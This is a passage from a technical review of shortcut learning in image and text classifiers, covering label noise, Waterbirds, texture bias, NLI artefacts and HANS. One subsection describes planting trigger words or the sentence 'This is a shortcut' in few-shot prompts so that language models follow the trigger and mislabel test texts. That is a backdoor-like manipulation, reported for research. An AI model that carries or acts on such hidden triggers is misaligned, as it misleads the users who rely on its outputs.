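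Qiao and Low found both effects in a simulation with 1,000 examples, 3,000 noise coordinates and a shortcut that was right 99 per cent of the time. With clean labels, the model classified new conflict examples almost perfectly. As they added label noise, errors rose much more on conflict examples than on other examples, and the decision boundary tilted towards the shortcut.

They also flipped 10 per cent of the labels in two photograph data sets and fine-tuned a pretrained network, giving the groups equal weight. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 61.4 per cent on Waterbirds and from 88.1 to 63.1 per cent on CelebA. These drops don't necessarily mean that the network relied more on the shortcut, because wrong labels also make the rare groups harder to learn. Suppose a keyword predicts the correct label in 990 of 1,000 messages, and the other ten are conflict examples. Flipping a tenth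 of the labels leaves nine of those ten correctly labelled, but it also makes 99 other messages look like conflict examples. Only one in twelve apparent conflict examples is then real.

On coloured digits, training methods that resist memorisation outperformed ordinary training as label noise increased. This advantage disappeared on the photographs. Qiao and Low suggest this happened because pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less, and because the shortcuts in real photographs may not be much easier to learn than the intended signals.

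### Set-ups in which noise helps

Label noise can also make a network use more of its input. Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, trained networks with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, then continued training with the correct labels. On slab data like those of Shah and colleagues, shuffling the linear cue reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to 50.3 per cent. With noisy pretraining, the same shuffling reduced accuracy only to 64.2 per cent, and shuffling the harder cues now lowered accuracy too. Vashisht and colleagues suggest that fitting the wrong labels requires a complex decision boundary, and that the network doesn't return to a simple one afterwards.

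The benefit was less clear on images. On Waterbirds with a perfectly predictive background, noisy pretraining raised accuracy on conflict examples from 38.5 to 44.1 per cent but lowered it on the others from 85.2 to 78.1 per cent. In another experiment, each image combined a digit with an item of clothing, and the digit matched the label 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary networks relied mainly on the clothing and were still 93.1 per cent accurate when the digits were shuffled. Networks with noisy pretraining were only 81.2 per cent accurate in the same test, so they relied more on the digit, which was the simpler but less reliable cue. Noisy pretraining seems to spread reliance across cues, which helps only if the network was relying too much on the wrong one.

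*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) studies a training algorithm that randomly flips a few labels during training. The flips stop an example's accidental details from consistently predicting its label, so memorisation stops growing, while the signal that many examples share continues to strengthen. The flips would not prevent the network from learning a shortcut, since many examples share that too, but they might still help against shortcuts by preserving the training signal from conflict examples.

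The wrong labels in these set-ups are temporary. Vashisht and colleagues corrected the labels before the final stage of training, and the training algorithm keeps changing which labels it flips. In ordinary messy data, a wrong label stays wrong on every pass, so memorising it always lowers the training loss.

### Early stopping and single-pass training

Memorisation takes time because all the examples that share a cue push its weight in the same direction, whereas only the example itself pushes the weights on its accidental details. In the two-cue model with 10,000 messages and $s=1{,}000$, the intended signal raises each message's margin ten times as much as the message's own noise does in the first step of gradient descent from zero. For messages on which the keyword is right, the keyword raises the margin 800 times as much as the noise does.

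*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer convolutional network trained on noisy labels learns in two stages. The network first learns the shared signal, fits all the correctly labelled examples and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true classes. Later it memorises some of the wrong labels, and its test error rises to at least half the label-noise rate. This bound applies to test inputs that reuse noise from the training inputs, so the error may be lower on entirely new inputs.

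Stopping between the two stages avoids the damage from wrong labels. This agrees with the earlier result of Wu and colleagues for linear models. The right stopping time can differ between layers of the same network. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that later layers were much more sensitive to wrong labels than earlier ones, so they trained the earlier layers for longer.

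Early stopping is less helpful against shortcuts. A network that has learned only the shortcut gets conflict examples and mislabelled examples wrong for the same reason, and stopping then prevents it from learning from either. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a linear shortcut delays learning a more complex signal, and that easier shortcuts delay it more. Stopping early also leaves the statistical skew towards the shortcut in place. To show the effect of this skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with the shortcut matching the label and one with it reversed, and duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut.

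Fine-tuning a pretrained language model often takes only one or a few passes through the data. In a single pass, each update uses a message the model hasn't trained on before, so the model can't have memorised its label. Conflict examples and wrong labels therefore keep their full influence on the updates, but the model can respond to them only by changing how it uses cues that messages share. Each step then follows, on average, the gradient of the loss on the whole population, where the classes overlap.

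The theory of non-separable data therefore describes training better than the maximum-margin theory does when training takes a single pass or stops before the model has memorised the exceptions. In both cases, training moves the weights towards their log-odds values, although it may end before the model reaches them or learns to extract the harder signals. This conclusion applies less well when messages are repeated or nearly identical, because the model can memorise those even in one pass. After many passes, when the training loss is close to zero, the maximum-margin theory describes training better, provided the calculation includes the accidental details that the model uses to memorise.

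## Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers do not control how often shape or background predicts the correct label in ordinary photographs, so they have to estimate how noisy each cue is. The estimate determines which theory applies. If the intended signal fully determines the label, the best classifier does not need a shortcut, and reliance on one must come from training or from imperfect recognition. Even the best classifier may use the shortcut, however, when the intended signal is noisy.

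### Texture and shape

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four convolutional networks (CNNs) assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time and ResNet-50, one of the four networks, chose it 22.1 per cent of the time.

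Shape and texture are both noisy cues on ImageNet, so this case tests how networks weigh imperfect cues. A standard ResNet-50 had the right class among its first five guesses for 92.9 per cent of photographs. A network that could combine only patches of 33 by 33 pixels reached 86.4 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues also repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on the repainted images reached 79.0 per cent. Repainting probably damages some of the shape information too, but local detail is clearly a strong predictor, and a preference for it may be close to optimal. The network trained on repainted images classified by shape in 81 per cent of cases where shape and texture conflicted, so the architecture can learn to use shape when texture doesn't predict the class.

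Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They point out that the borrowed textures contained fragments of shape and covered the background as well as the object. In addition, people answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained after each change. CLIP is a family of models trained to match images with captions.

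| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision Transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP Vision Transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. However, by their measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. The drop may therefore be larger for shape partly because the shuffle removed more shape than the filter removed texture. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates artificial edges.

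The two experiments also measure different things. Suppose texture adds 3 to the score of the right class and shape adds 2. Removing the texture leaves a score of 2, so the answer is still right. But if the texture belongs to another class, that class wins 3 to 2. A network can therefore lose little accuracy when texture is removed and still follow texture in most images where it conflicts with shape.

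The suppression results are better evidence that reliance on a cue depends on training and data. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 retained when local shape was suppressed. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on satellite images, and these networks relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs. Texture is arguably the intended signal in satellite images, since a field or a residential area has no characteristic outline.

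### Backgrounds and hair colour

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds onto backgrounds that matched the type of bird 95 per cent of the time. The bird always determines the label, so the intended signal is perfect and the background is a noisy shortcut. In theory, the maximum-margin classifier then ignores the background, unless memorising the mismatched examples requires a smaller weight norm than relying on the bird.

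Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied how often the background matched the bird in the training images and trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each version. They then tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
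|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The networks could recognise the birds about equally well in all three cases, but a conflicting background overrode that information. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The theory's linear models, which also add up the contributions of separate cues, therefore describe the network's last step quite well.

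Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4 per cent when bird and background matched in 95 per cent of training images, and 36.1 per cent when they always matched. These figures are close to those for the original task, so backgrounds were not simply easier to use than birds. Both cues may be easy for a pretrained network to use, in which case Waterbirds is a poor test of simplicity bias.

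Another reason the network may use the background is that it makes mistakes in recognising birds, as in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues. This explanation is incomplete for a network that has fitted its training set, because such a network makes hardly any mistakes on the training images.

CelebA is less clear. Puli and colleagues treated hair colour as a perfect signal, but hair comes in intermediate shades, so the label "blond" is probably noisy near the boundary. Blond women make up 14 per cent of the data and other women 44 per cent, while blond men make up 1 per cent and other men 41 per cent. The odds of being blond are therefore more than ten times as high for women as for men. If a photograph shows hair between dark blond and light brown, the best classifier for these data would take gender into account. CelebA thus tests how a classifier weighs noisy cues as well as the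 maximum-margin theory, and low accuracy on blond men does not by itself show that the classifier relies too much on gender.

### Hospital and scanner marks

In medical images, the intended signal is usually noisy because an X-ray isn't always enough to make a diagnosis, so the hospital it came from can be useful evidence. Suppose 30 per cent of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 3 per cent of those from another. If the appearance of the lungs multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five, the probability is 68 per cent at the first hospital and 13 per cent at the second. The best classifier for the pooled data would therefore give identical lungs different probabilities depending on the hospital.

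The well-known example of this shortcut comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks transfer between hospitals. The log-odds theory explains such a shortcut without simplicity bias, but a hospital's metal token may also be much easier to recognise than pneumonia, so simplicity bias could contribute too.

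The same problem appeared in COVID-19 detectors. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Using training images from a single region did not solve the problem. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that accuracy was high on images from familiar sources but poor on those from unfamiliar ones. They suggest that networks can use differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning.

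A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is weak evidence of a shortcut on its own, because the patients may differ too. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* uses a more specific test. It takes models trained on one British data set, tests them on patients from a hospital in Leeds, and varies which of those patients count as positive. One version also counts patients with other kinds of pneumonia as positive. Comparing the versions can help show whether a model detects COVID-19 or pneumonia in general.

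Some apparent shortcuts are legitimate evidence in medicine. When Burgert and colleagues trained networks on five sets of medical images, removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of them. In skin and tissue images, colour can be part of the diagnosis. A chest drain, however, is a treatment for a collapsed lung. In one widely used X-ray collection, most of the images labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a drain, but a detector that relies on the drain would miss patients who have not yet been treated.

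### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on conflict examples may never have learned the intended signal, or it may have learned the signal and given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues separated these possibilities with a method they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer. A ResNet-50 then turns each image into 2,048 numbers.
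3. Compute these numbers for images held out from training, and rescale each number to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Select a balanced subset by keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing equally many from each of the others. The shortcut no longer predicts the label in this subset.
5. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights helps to remove irrelevant numbers.
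6. Repeat with ten random subsets and average the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on CelebA. Since the earlier layers stayed fixed, they must already have represented the birds and the hair colour in a form that a linear classifier could use. Average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 95.3 to 91.3 per cent on CelebA, so the shortcut had been raising accuracy on i.i.d. data.

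The balanced images alone could not have produced this accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on them, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 77.8 per cent on CelebA. Refitting the last layer on balanced subsets of the original training images gave 90.2 and 80.7 per cent, which was also lower than with held-out images. This is probably because the network had already fitted the training images, so its internal features separated their classes more cleanly than the classes of new images.

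Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied the same procedure to networks trained with group DRO, a method that uses group labels to reduce the loss on the worst group. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.6 per cent with group DRO and 68.8 per cent with ordinary training. After retraining, it was 90.0 per cent with group DRO and 91.1 per cent with ordinary training. Group DRO's internal features were no better than those from ordinary training, so it had mainly improved how the last layer weighted them.

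Underweighting of shape features in the last layer explains less of the preference for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted pictures, which raised the proportion of its decisions based on shape from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent. Training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4 per cent. The earlier layers therefore contained some unused information about shape, but much less than they could have learned.

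The intended signal and the shortcut can also be hard to separate. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) found that a linear classifier could read both from pretrained networks, but that the shortcut was difficult to remove even when fully known. On medical images, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that retraining the last layer could improve performance on the worst group but left the classifier susceptible to shortcuts. Izmailov and colleagues saw little benefit on the chest-drain data, where they suggest the original network already weighted its features correctly.

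### When the harder cue is missing from the network

In other experiments, networks never learned the harder cue. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained a five-layer network on 32-bit strings. Half of each string contained an easy, linear cue, and the other half a parity cue that was right 90 per cent of the time. The network relied more on the easy cue even when it was right only 80 per cent of the time. A linear classifier could not reliably recover the parity cue from the last hidden layer, and nonlinear classifiers did little better, so retraining the last layer would not have helped this network.

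The parity cue has the larger log-odds weight here, at 2.2 against 1.4, so the network failed to learn the cue rather than to weigh it correctly. It had only 256 training examples, few enough for a network to memorise the exceptions. This fits Paren's later finding that networks with at least 80,000 examples came to use the more reliable cue.

Hermann and Lampinen found a related effect using pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, networks trained from scratch represented colour much more clearly than shape. In some layers, shape was even harder to recover than before training. But when one property predicted the label perfectly and another was only correlated with that property, training always strengthened the representation of the perfectly predictive one. This agrees with the starvation theory.

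Pretraining could explain why these results differ from those on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50s with and without ImageNet pretraining. They also kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a last layer for the new task. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Network | Waterbirds, original last layer | Waterbirds, retrained last layer | CelebA, original last layer | CelebA, retrained last layer |
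|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the task | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on the task from scratch | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, pretraining explains most of the success of retraining the last layer. A pretrained network that had never been trained on Waterbirds images did nearly as well as one that had, while a network trained from scratch learned little about birds that a new last layer could use. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this failure to the small training set. Pretraining is not always necessary, because on the much larger CelebA dataset, a network trained from scratch learned hair colour well, but its original last layer gave it too little weight.

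Conflict examples, in which the shortcut points to the wrong class, also affect what a network learns. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on Shah and colleagues' images, each of which joins a digit and a vehicle. When the digit pointed to the wrong class in 1 or 5 per cent of images, they could recover the vehicle class almost perfectly from the networks. When the digit was always right, they could recover it no better than from a network trained on digits alone. A network can therefore learn a harder cue without pretraining if it has enough data and the shortcut sometimes fails.

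With coloured digits, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0 to 77.3 per cent, even though colour had matched the label in every original training example. The original training may still have taught the network nothing about the digits' shape, because Hermann and Lampinen could recover shapes, textures and colours from untrained networks with accuracy well above chance.

Pretraining may also change which cue is easier, as it did for Lim and colleagues' pictures of cats and dogs. But the network may still lose useful features during later training, especially if labels are wrong. *Freeze then Train* tested this on Waterbirds by flipping labels while keeping the background's agreement with the recorded label at 95 per cent. With correct labels, training on the task raised worst-group accuracy, measured after last-layer retraining, by 1.8 points over the pretrained network.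 With 10 per cent of labels flipped, training lowered that accuracy by 5.5 points. The harm began at 6 per cent, just after label errors became more common than errors in the background cue. On CelebA, training on the task still helped, but the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

This agrees with the paper's result for two-layer linear networks. Wrong labels can therefore damage the representation of the intended signal as well as the weights in the last layer.

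### Larger pretrained models

More capable image models have better features, but may still weight them badly. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on CelebA, with different architectures and pretraining. Before last-layer retraining, the highest worst-group accuracy was only 51 per cent, from a ResNet-101. ConvNeXt XLarge, a newer and larger convolutional network, had higher average accuracy but lower worst-group accuracy. After retraining, models with higher average accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, and the highest worst-group accuracy was 92.2 per cent.

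Waterbirds is no longer a useful test of what models pretrained on large datasets learn. ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 94 per cent worst-group accuracy without training its earlier layers on Waterbirds. Training those layers too raised this only to 94.3 per cent. The pretraining data already included many of the bird types as classes.

In suppression tests by Burgert and colleagues, the CLIP model matched people most closely. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions encourages a model to represent meaning instead of low-level detail. However, CLIP models also train on different images from those in ImageNet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the captions.

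Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP models. They strengthened the bias in ResNet versions by replacing the ReLU activations with smoother ones. In a Vision Transformer, they multiplied the weights of the normalisation layers by a constant. A smaller constant strengthens the bias, and a larger one weakens it.

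One study measured the bias by separating images into broad patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies), gradually blending one of these components from one image into another, and recording how much the model's scores changed. It then divided the sensitivity to broad patterns by the sensitivity to fine detail. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the smoothest activation raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. An architecture's ratio can also change with training. The deeper ResNet-101 had a higher ratio than ResNet-50 before fine-tuning and a much lower one afterwards.

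The table compares the ordinary setting with the best one for three kinds of test. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over the original test set and two newer ones. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and both missed and false identifications lower the F1 score. The attack searches for small pixel changes that cause the model to make mistakes.

| Model and test | Ordinary setting | Best setting | Bias at the best setting |
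|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 accuracy | 90.7% | 92.0% | Stronger |
| ResNet-50, iWildCam F1 | 34.9% | 36.6% | Slightly stronger |
| ResNet-50, accuracy under attack | 41.2% | 41.2% | Unchanged |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 accuracy | 93.7% | 94.0% | Stronger |
| Vision Transformer, iWildCam F1 | 35.3% | 36.7% | Weaker |
| Vision Transformer, accuracy under attack | 21.7% | 32.5% | Weaker |

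Chang and colleagues conclude that different tasks need different amounts of simplicity bias. The contrast between ordinary accuracy and resistance to this attack is convincing evidence for this. Strengthening the ResNet-50's bias to the level that gave the best CIFAR-10 accuracy reduced its accuracy under attack to 26.6 per cent.

The iWildCam results are much less clear, because the scores in the table average familiar and shifted test data. For ResNet-50, the improvement in the best average came entirely from familiar data, where the score rose from 42.5 to 46.2 per cent. On shifted data, the score fell slightly, from 27.4 to 27.0 per cent. For the Vision Transformer, strengthening the bias and weakening it each raised the score on shifted data by about two points.

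None of these tests distinguishes a shortcut from the intended signal. A preference for broad patterns could reduce reliance on misleading fine texture, but it could also increase reliance on background colour. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to vary the bias in the same way and measure accuracy on examples where the shortcut and the intended signal conflict.

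## Evidence from text classifiers built on language models

Researchers have built large sets of conflict examples for text, many of them for natural language inference, the task on which Ravuru and Srivastava compared BERT and RoBERTa. In this task, the classifier labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as "entailment" if the premise implies that the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" if it implies that the hypothesis is false, and "neutral" if it does neither.

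### Clues in the hypotheses

Two widely used data sets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), came from crowd workers who read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier only on the words of the hypotheses. It classified 67.0 per cent of SNLI test examples and about 53 per cent of MNLI ones correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35 per cent.

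To contradict a premise, the workers often wrote "nobody" or "never", or described someone as sleeping. For an entailed hypothesis, they might replace "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral one they added a purpose or a reason. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, because their sample answers mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

Such clues are common. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a finding by Poliak and colleagues that classifiers given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference data sets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on the other models' hypotheses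 than on SNLI, so the different models' hypotheses seem to contain some of the same clues.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether classifiers given both sentences used the clues. They split the test examples into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three full classifiers scored 93.4 per cent on the first group and 72.7 per cent on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap is consistent with that, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons. But a classifier that used only these clues would have failed on nearly all of the second group, so this one must also have used the premise.

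### Word overlap

A classifier can also compare the premise and hypothesis superficially. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. A model using this rule would wrongly label "The doctor was paid by the actor" as entailing "The doctor paid the actor".

Among MNLI training examples with complete overlap, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not, so the rule is right 89 per cent of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn those as a separate pattern, and the rule is then right in 94 per cent of the remaining cases. That leaves only 128 of MNLI's 392,702 training examples from which the model can learn that word order matters.

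McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples of each. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the examples. HANS tests whether classifiers assume that a premise entails any sentence made from its words, and it also tests two narrower versions of this rule. One is that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, which fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". The other is that a premise entails any complete clause or phrase within it, which fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

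BERT scored 84 per cent on MNLI and at least 95 per cent on the entailed examples in HANS. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the examples that aren't entailed, where the rules fail, along with later results from Ravuru and Srivastava.

| Model trained on MNLI | Same words, different order | Unbroken stretch of words | Complete clause or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, McCoy and colleagues | 16% | 4% | 16% |
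| BERT, Ravuru and Srivastava | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| RoBERTa, Ravuru and Srivastava | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |

People also find HANS hard, but they make different mistakes from the models. Crowd workers were right on 75 per cent of entailed examples and 77 per cent of non-entailed examples, so they were not relying on word overlap.

McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the architecture. Other work had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, and they argue that BERT hadn't learned from MNLI to use this distinction in inference. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100 per cent. BERT also generalised beyond the templates it was trained on. When they left some templates out of the added data, accuracy on one of these, with sentences such as "Probably the artists saw the authors",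 still rose from 8 to 84 per cent. But accuracy fell to zero on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, probably because the added data still contained passives that don't.

HANS may exaggerate how much models rely on word overlap in ordinary text. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) tested RoBERTa-large on two sets of examples with high overlap but no entailment. It scored 56.2 per cent on those from HANS and 93.6 per cent on those from MNLI. The HANS examples often depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive, so a model can fail because it never learned how the construction affects inference. Still, nearly all of BERT's errors on HANS were wrong predictions of entailment, which suggests that it falls back on overlap when it can't use the grammar.

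Some newer models that weren't trained for the task do no better on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, scored 52.3 per cent with a few worked examples in its prompt, where chance is 50. This overall score doesn't show whether the model followed word overlap or guessed.

### Is every informative word an artefact?

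Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should carry any information about the label in data that test understanding. Their reason is that context can always change what a word contributes to the meaning, for example through negation or sarcasm, so a competent reader would not judge a text by one word. They call any correlation between a single word and the label in such data an artefact.

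They model how artefacts arise. Suppose a word would appear equally often in both classes, but annotators discard a share $r$ of the negative examples that contain it. The share of positive labels among the remaining examples with that word is

$$P(y=1\mid \text{word})=\frac{1}{2-r},$$

or 56 per cent if $r=0.2$. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce this bias but makes it easier to detect. In their test on SNLI, which corrects for checking 28,000 words, a word that occurs 100 times is an artefact if about 57 per cent of its examples share a label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36 per cent is enough, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The test thus flags ordinary words such as "for" and "near".

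Gardner and colleagues tested whether models had learned these correlations by giving them single words with no other text. A model trained on SNLI gave a label 8 to 15 points more probability for words strongly correlated with that label than for weakly correlated ones. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that such unnatural inputs may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

By this definition, all six cues in the threat filter are artefacts, including the five signs of intent. Eisenstein objects that the standard is almost impossible to meet. In his toy grammar for restaurant reviews, meeting it would require removing the link between "pizza" and praise, and also having reviewers write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious", and "wasn't delicious" as often as "was disappointing". People don't write in those proportions, and annotator bias doesn't cause the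 imbalance. Some of the correlations also change more easily than others. Another group of customers may dislike pizza, but "delicious" would stop indicating praise only if its meaning or typical use changed.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often conflate when they call a cue "spurious". A cue is *necessary* to the extent that changing it would change the label, and *sufficient* to the extent that adding it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the review's sentiment. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient. Word overlap plays a similar role in entailment, since replacing "doctor" with "teacher" in an entailed hypothesis usually makes it neutral. A good classifier should ignore the director's name, but it must respond to "not" and to overlap without treating either as sufficient.

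The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word "amazing" helps a system that only has to classify reviews accurately. Their standard makes sense for designing a test of language understanding, but it doesn't identify which correlations will hurt a deployed classifier.

### What pretraining changes

RoBERTa did much better than BERT on HANS after training on the same inference data. The two have nearly the same architecture, so the likely cause is RoBERTa's longer pretraining on more text. This fits the main claim of *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), that RoBERTa eventually acquires a preference for linguistic generalisations.

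Lovering and colleagues (2021) offer a more general account, which *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises and extends to reinforcement learning. In this account, a cue's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easily the cue can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. Extractability is a form of availability. The evidence includes conflict examples, which are common in HANS-like training data and very rare in MNLI.

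In question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found that models with more parameters and more pretraining data generally relied less on known shortcuts. Training on many tasks did not reliably help. Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, came close to the human level of bias, while the similar T0 was more biased than models fine-tuned on a single data set. Models trained directly on a second data set still showed more bias than people, so good accuracy on shifted data doesn't prove that a model has stopped using shortcuts.

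Pretraining can also introduce shortcuts that fine-tuning leaves in place. *LEVI* (2024) cites a proof by Xue and colleagues that this can happen even if the fine-tuning data do not contain the correlation behind the shortcut. In a linear model, if pretraining gave "garrotte" a positive weight and no fine-tuning message contains the word, the gradient for that weight is always zero, so the weight never changes.

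### Shortcuts in the prompt

A large language model can learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted shortcuts in prompts containing four examples. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the end of every example with one of the two labels. They then added the trigger to test texts with the other label.

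The table averages their results for the OPT family of models over three sentiment data sets and one for offensive language.

| OPT model (parameters) | Accuracy without triggers | Drop with a trigger word | Drop with a trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
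| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Adding the triggers only to the prompt changed accuracy by less than five points on nearly every sentiment test, and adding them only to the test texts changed it by less than four. The models must therefore have connected the trigger with the label. A writing style, such as imitation Shakespeare, also worked as a trigger. When the prompt had eight examples, putting a trigger in one did more damage than putting it in four.

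Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. The OPT results support this only weakly, because the trend for words depends mostly on the largest model and there is hardly any trend for sentences. In the older GPT-2 family, the trigger word reduced the larger model's accuracy far more, but the smaller model's accuracy was already near chance and could not fall much. All these models are far weaker than those of 2026.

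The prompts resemble separable training data in which two cues each predict the label perfectly. The four examples are consistent with detecting either sentiment or the trigger, so the model's choice depends on preferences it acquired in pretraining. People would ignore the trigger because they already know what a review is for.

Studies of newer models often report correlations instead of deliberately adding a cue to the data. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models drew inferences from metaphors more accurately when the premise and hypothesis shared more words. The models may have used the overlap as a shortcut, but pairs with more shared words may also be easier to understand.

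### Finding the cues a model uses

*UNMASK*, the method of Ravuru and Srivastava, searches for shortcuts without being told what to look for, and then tests whether a model uses them:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from 5,000 training examples, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that can check any text for the pattern.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and the method removes duplicates.
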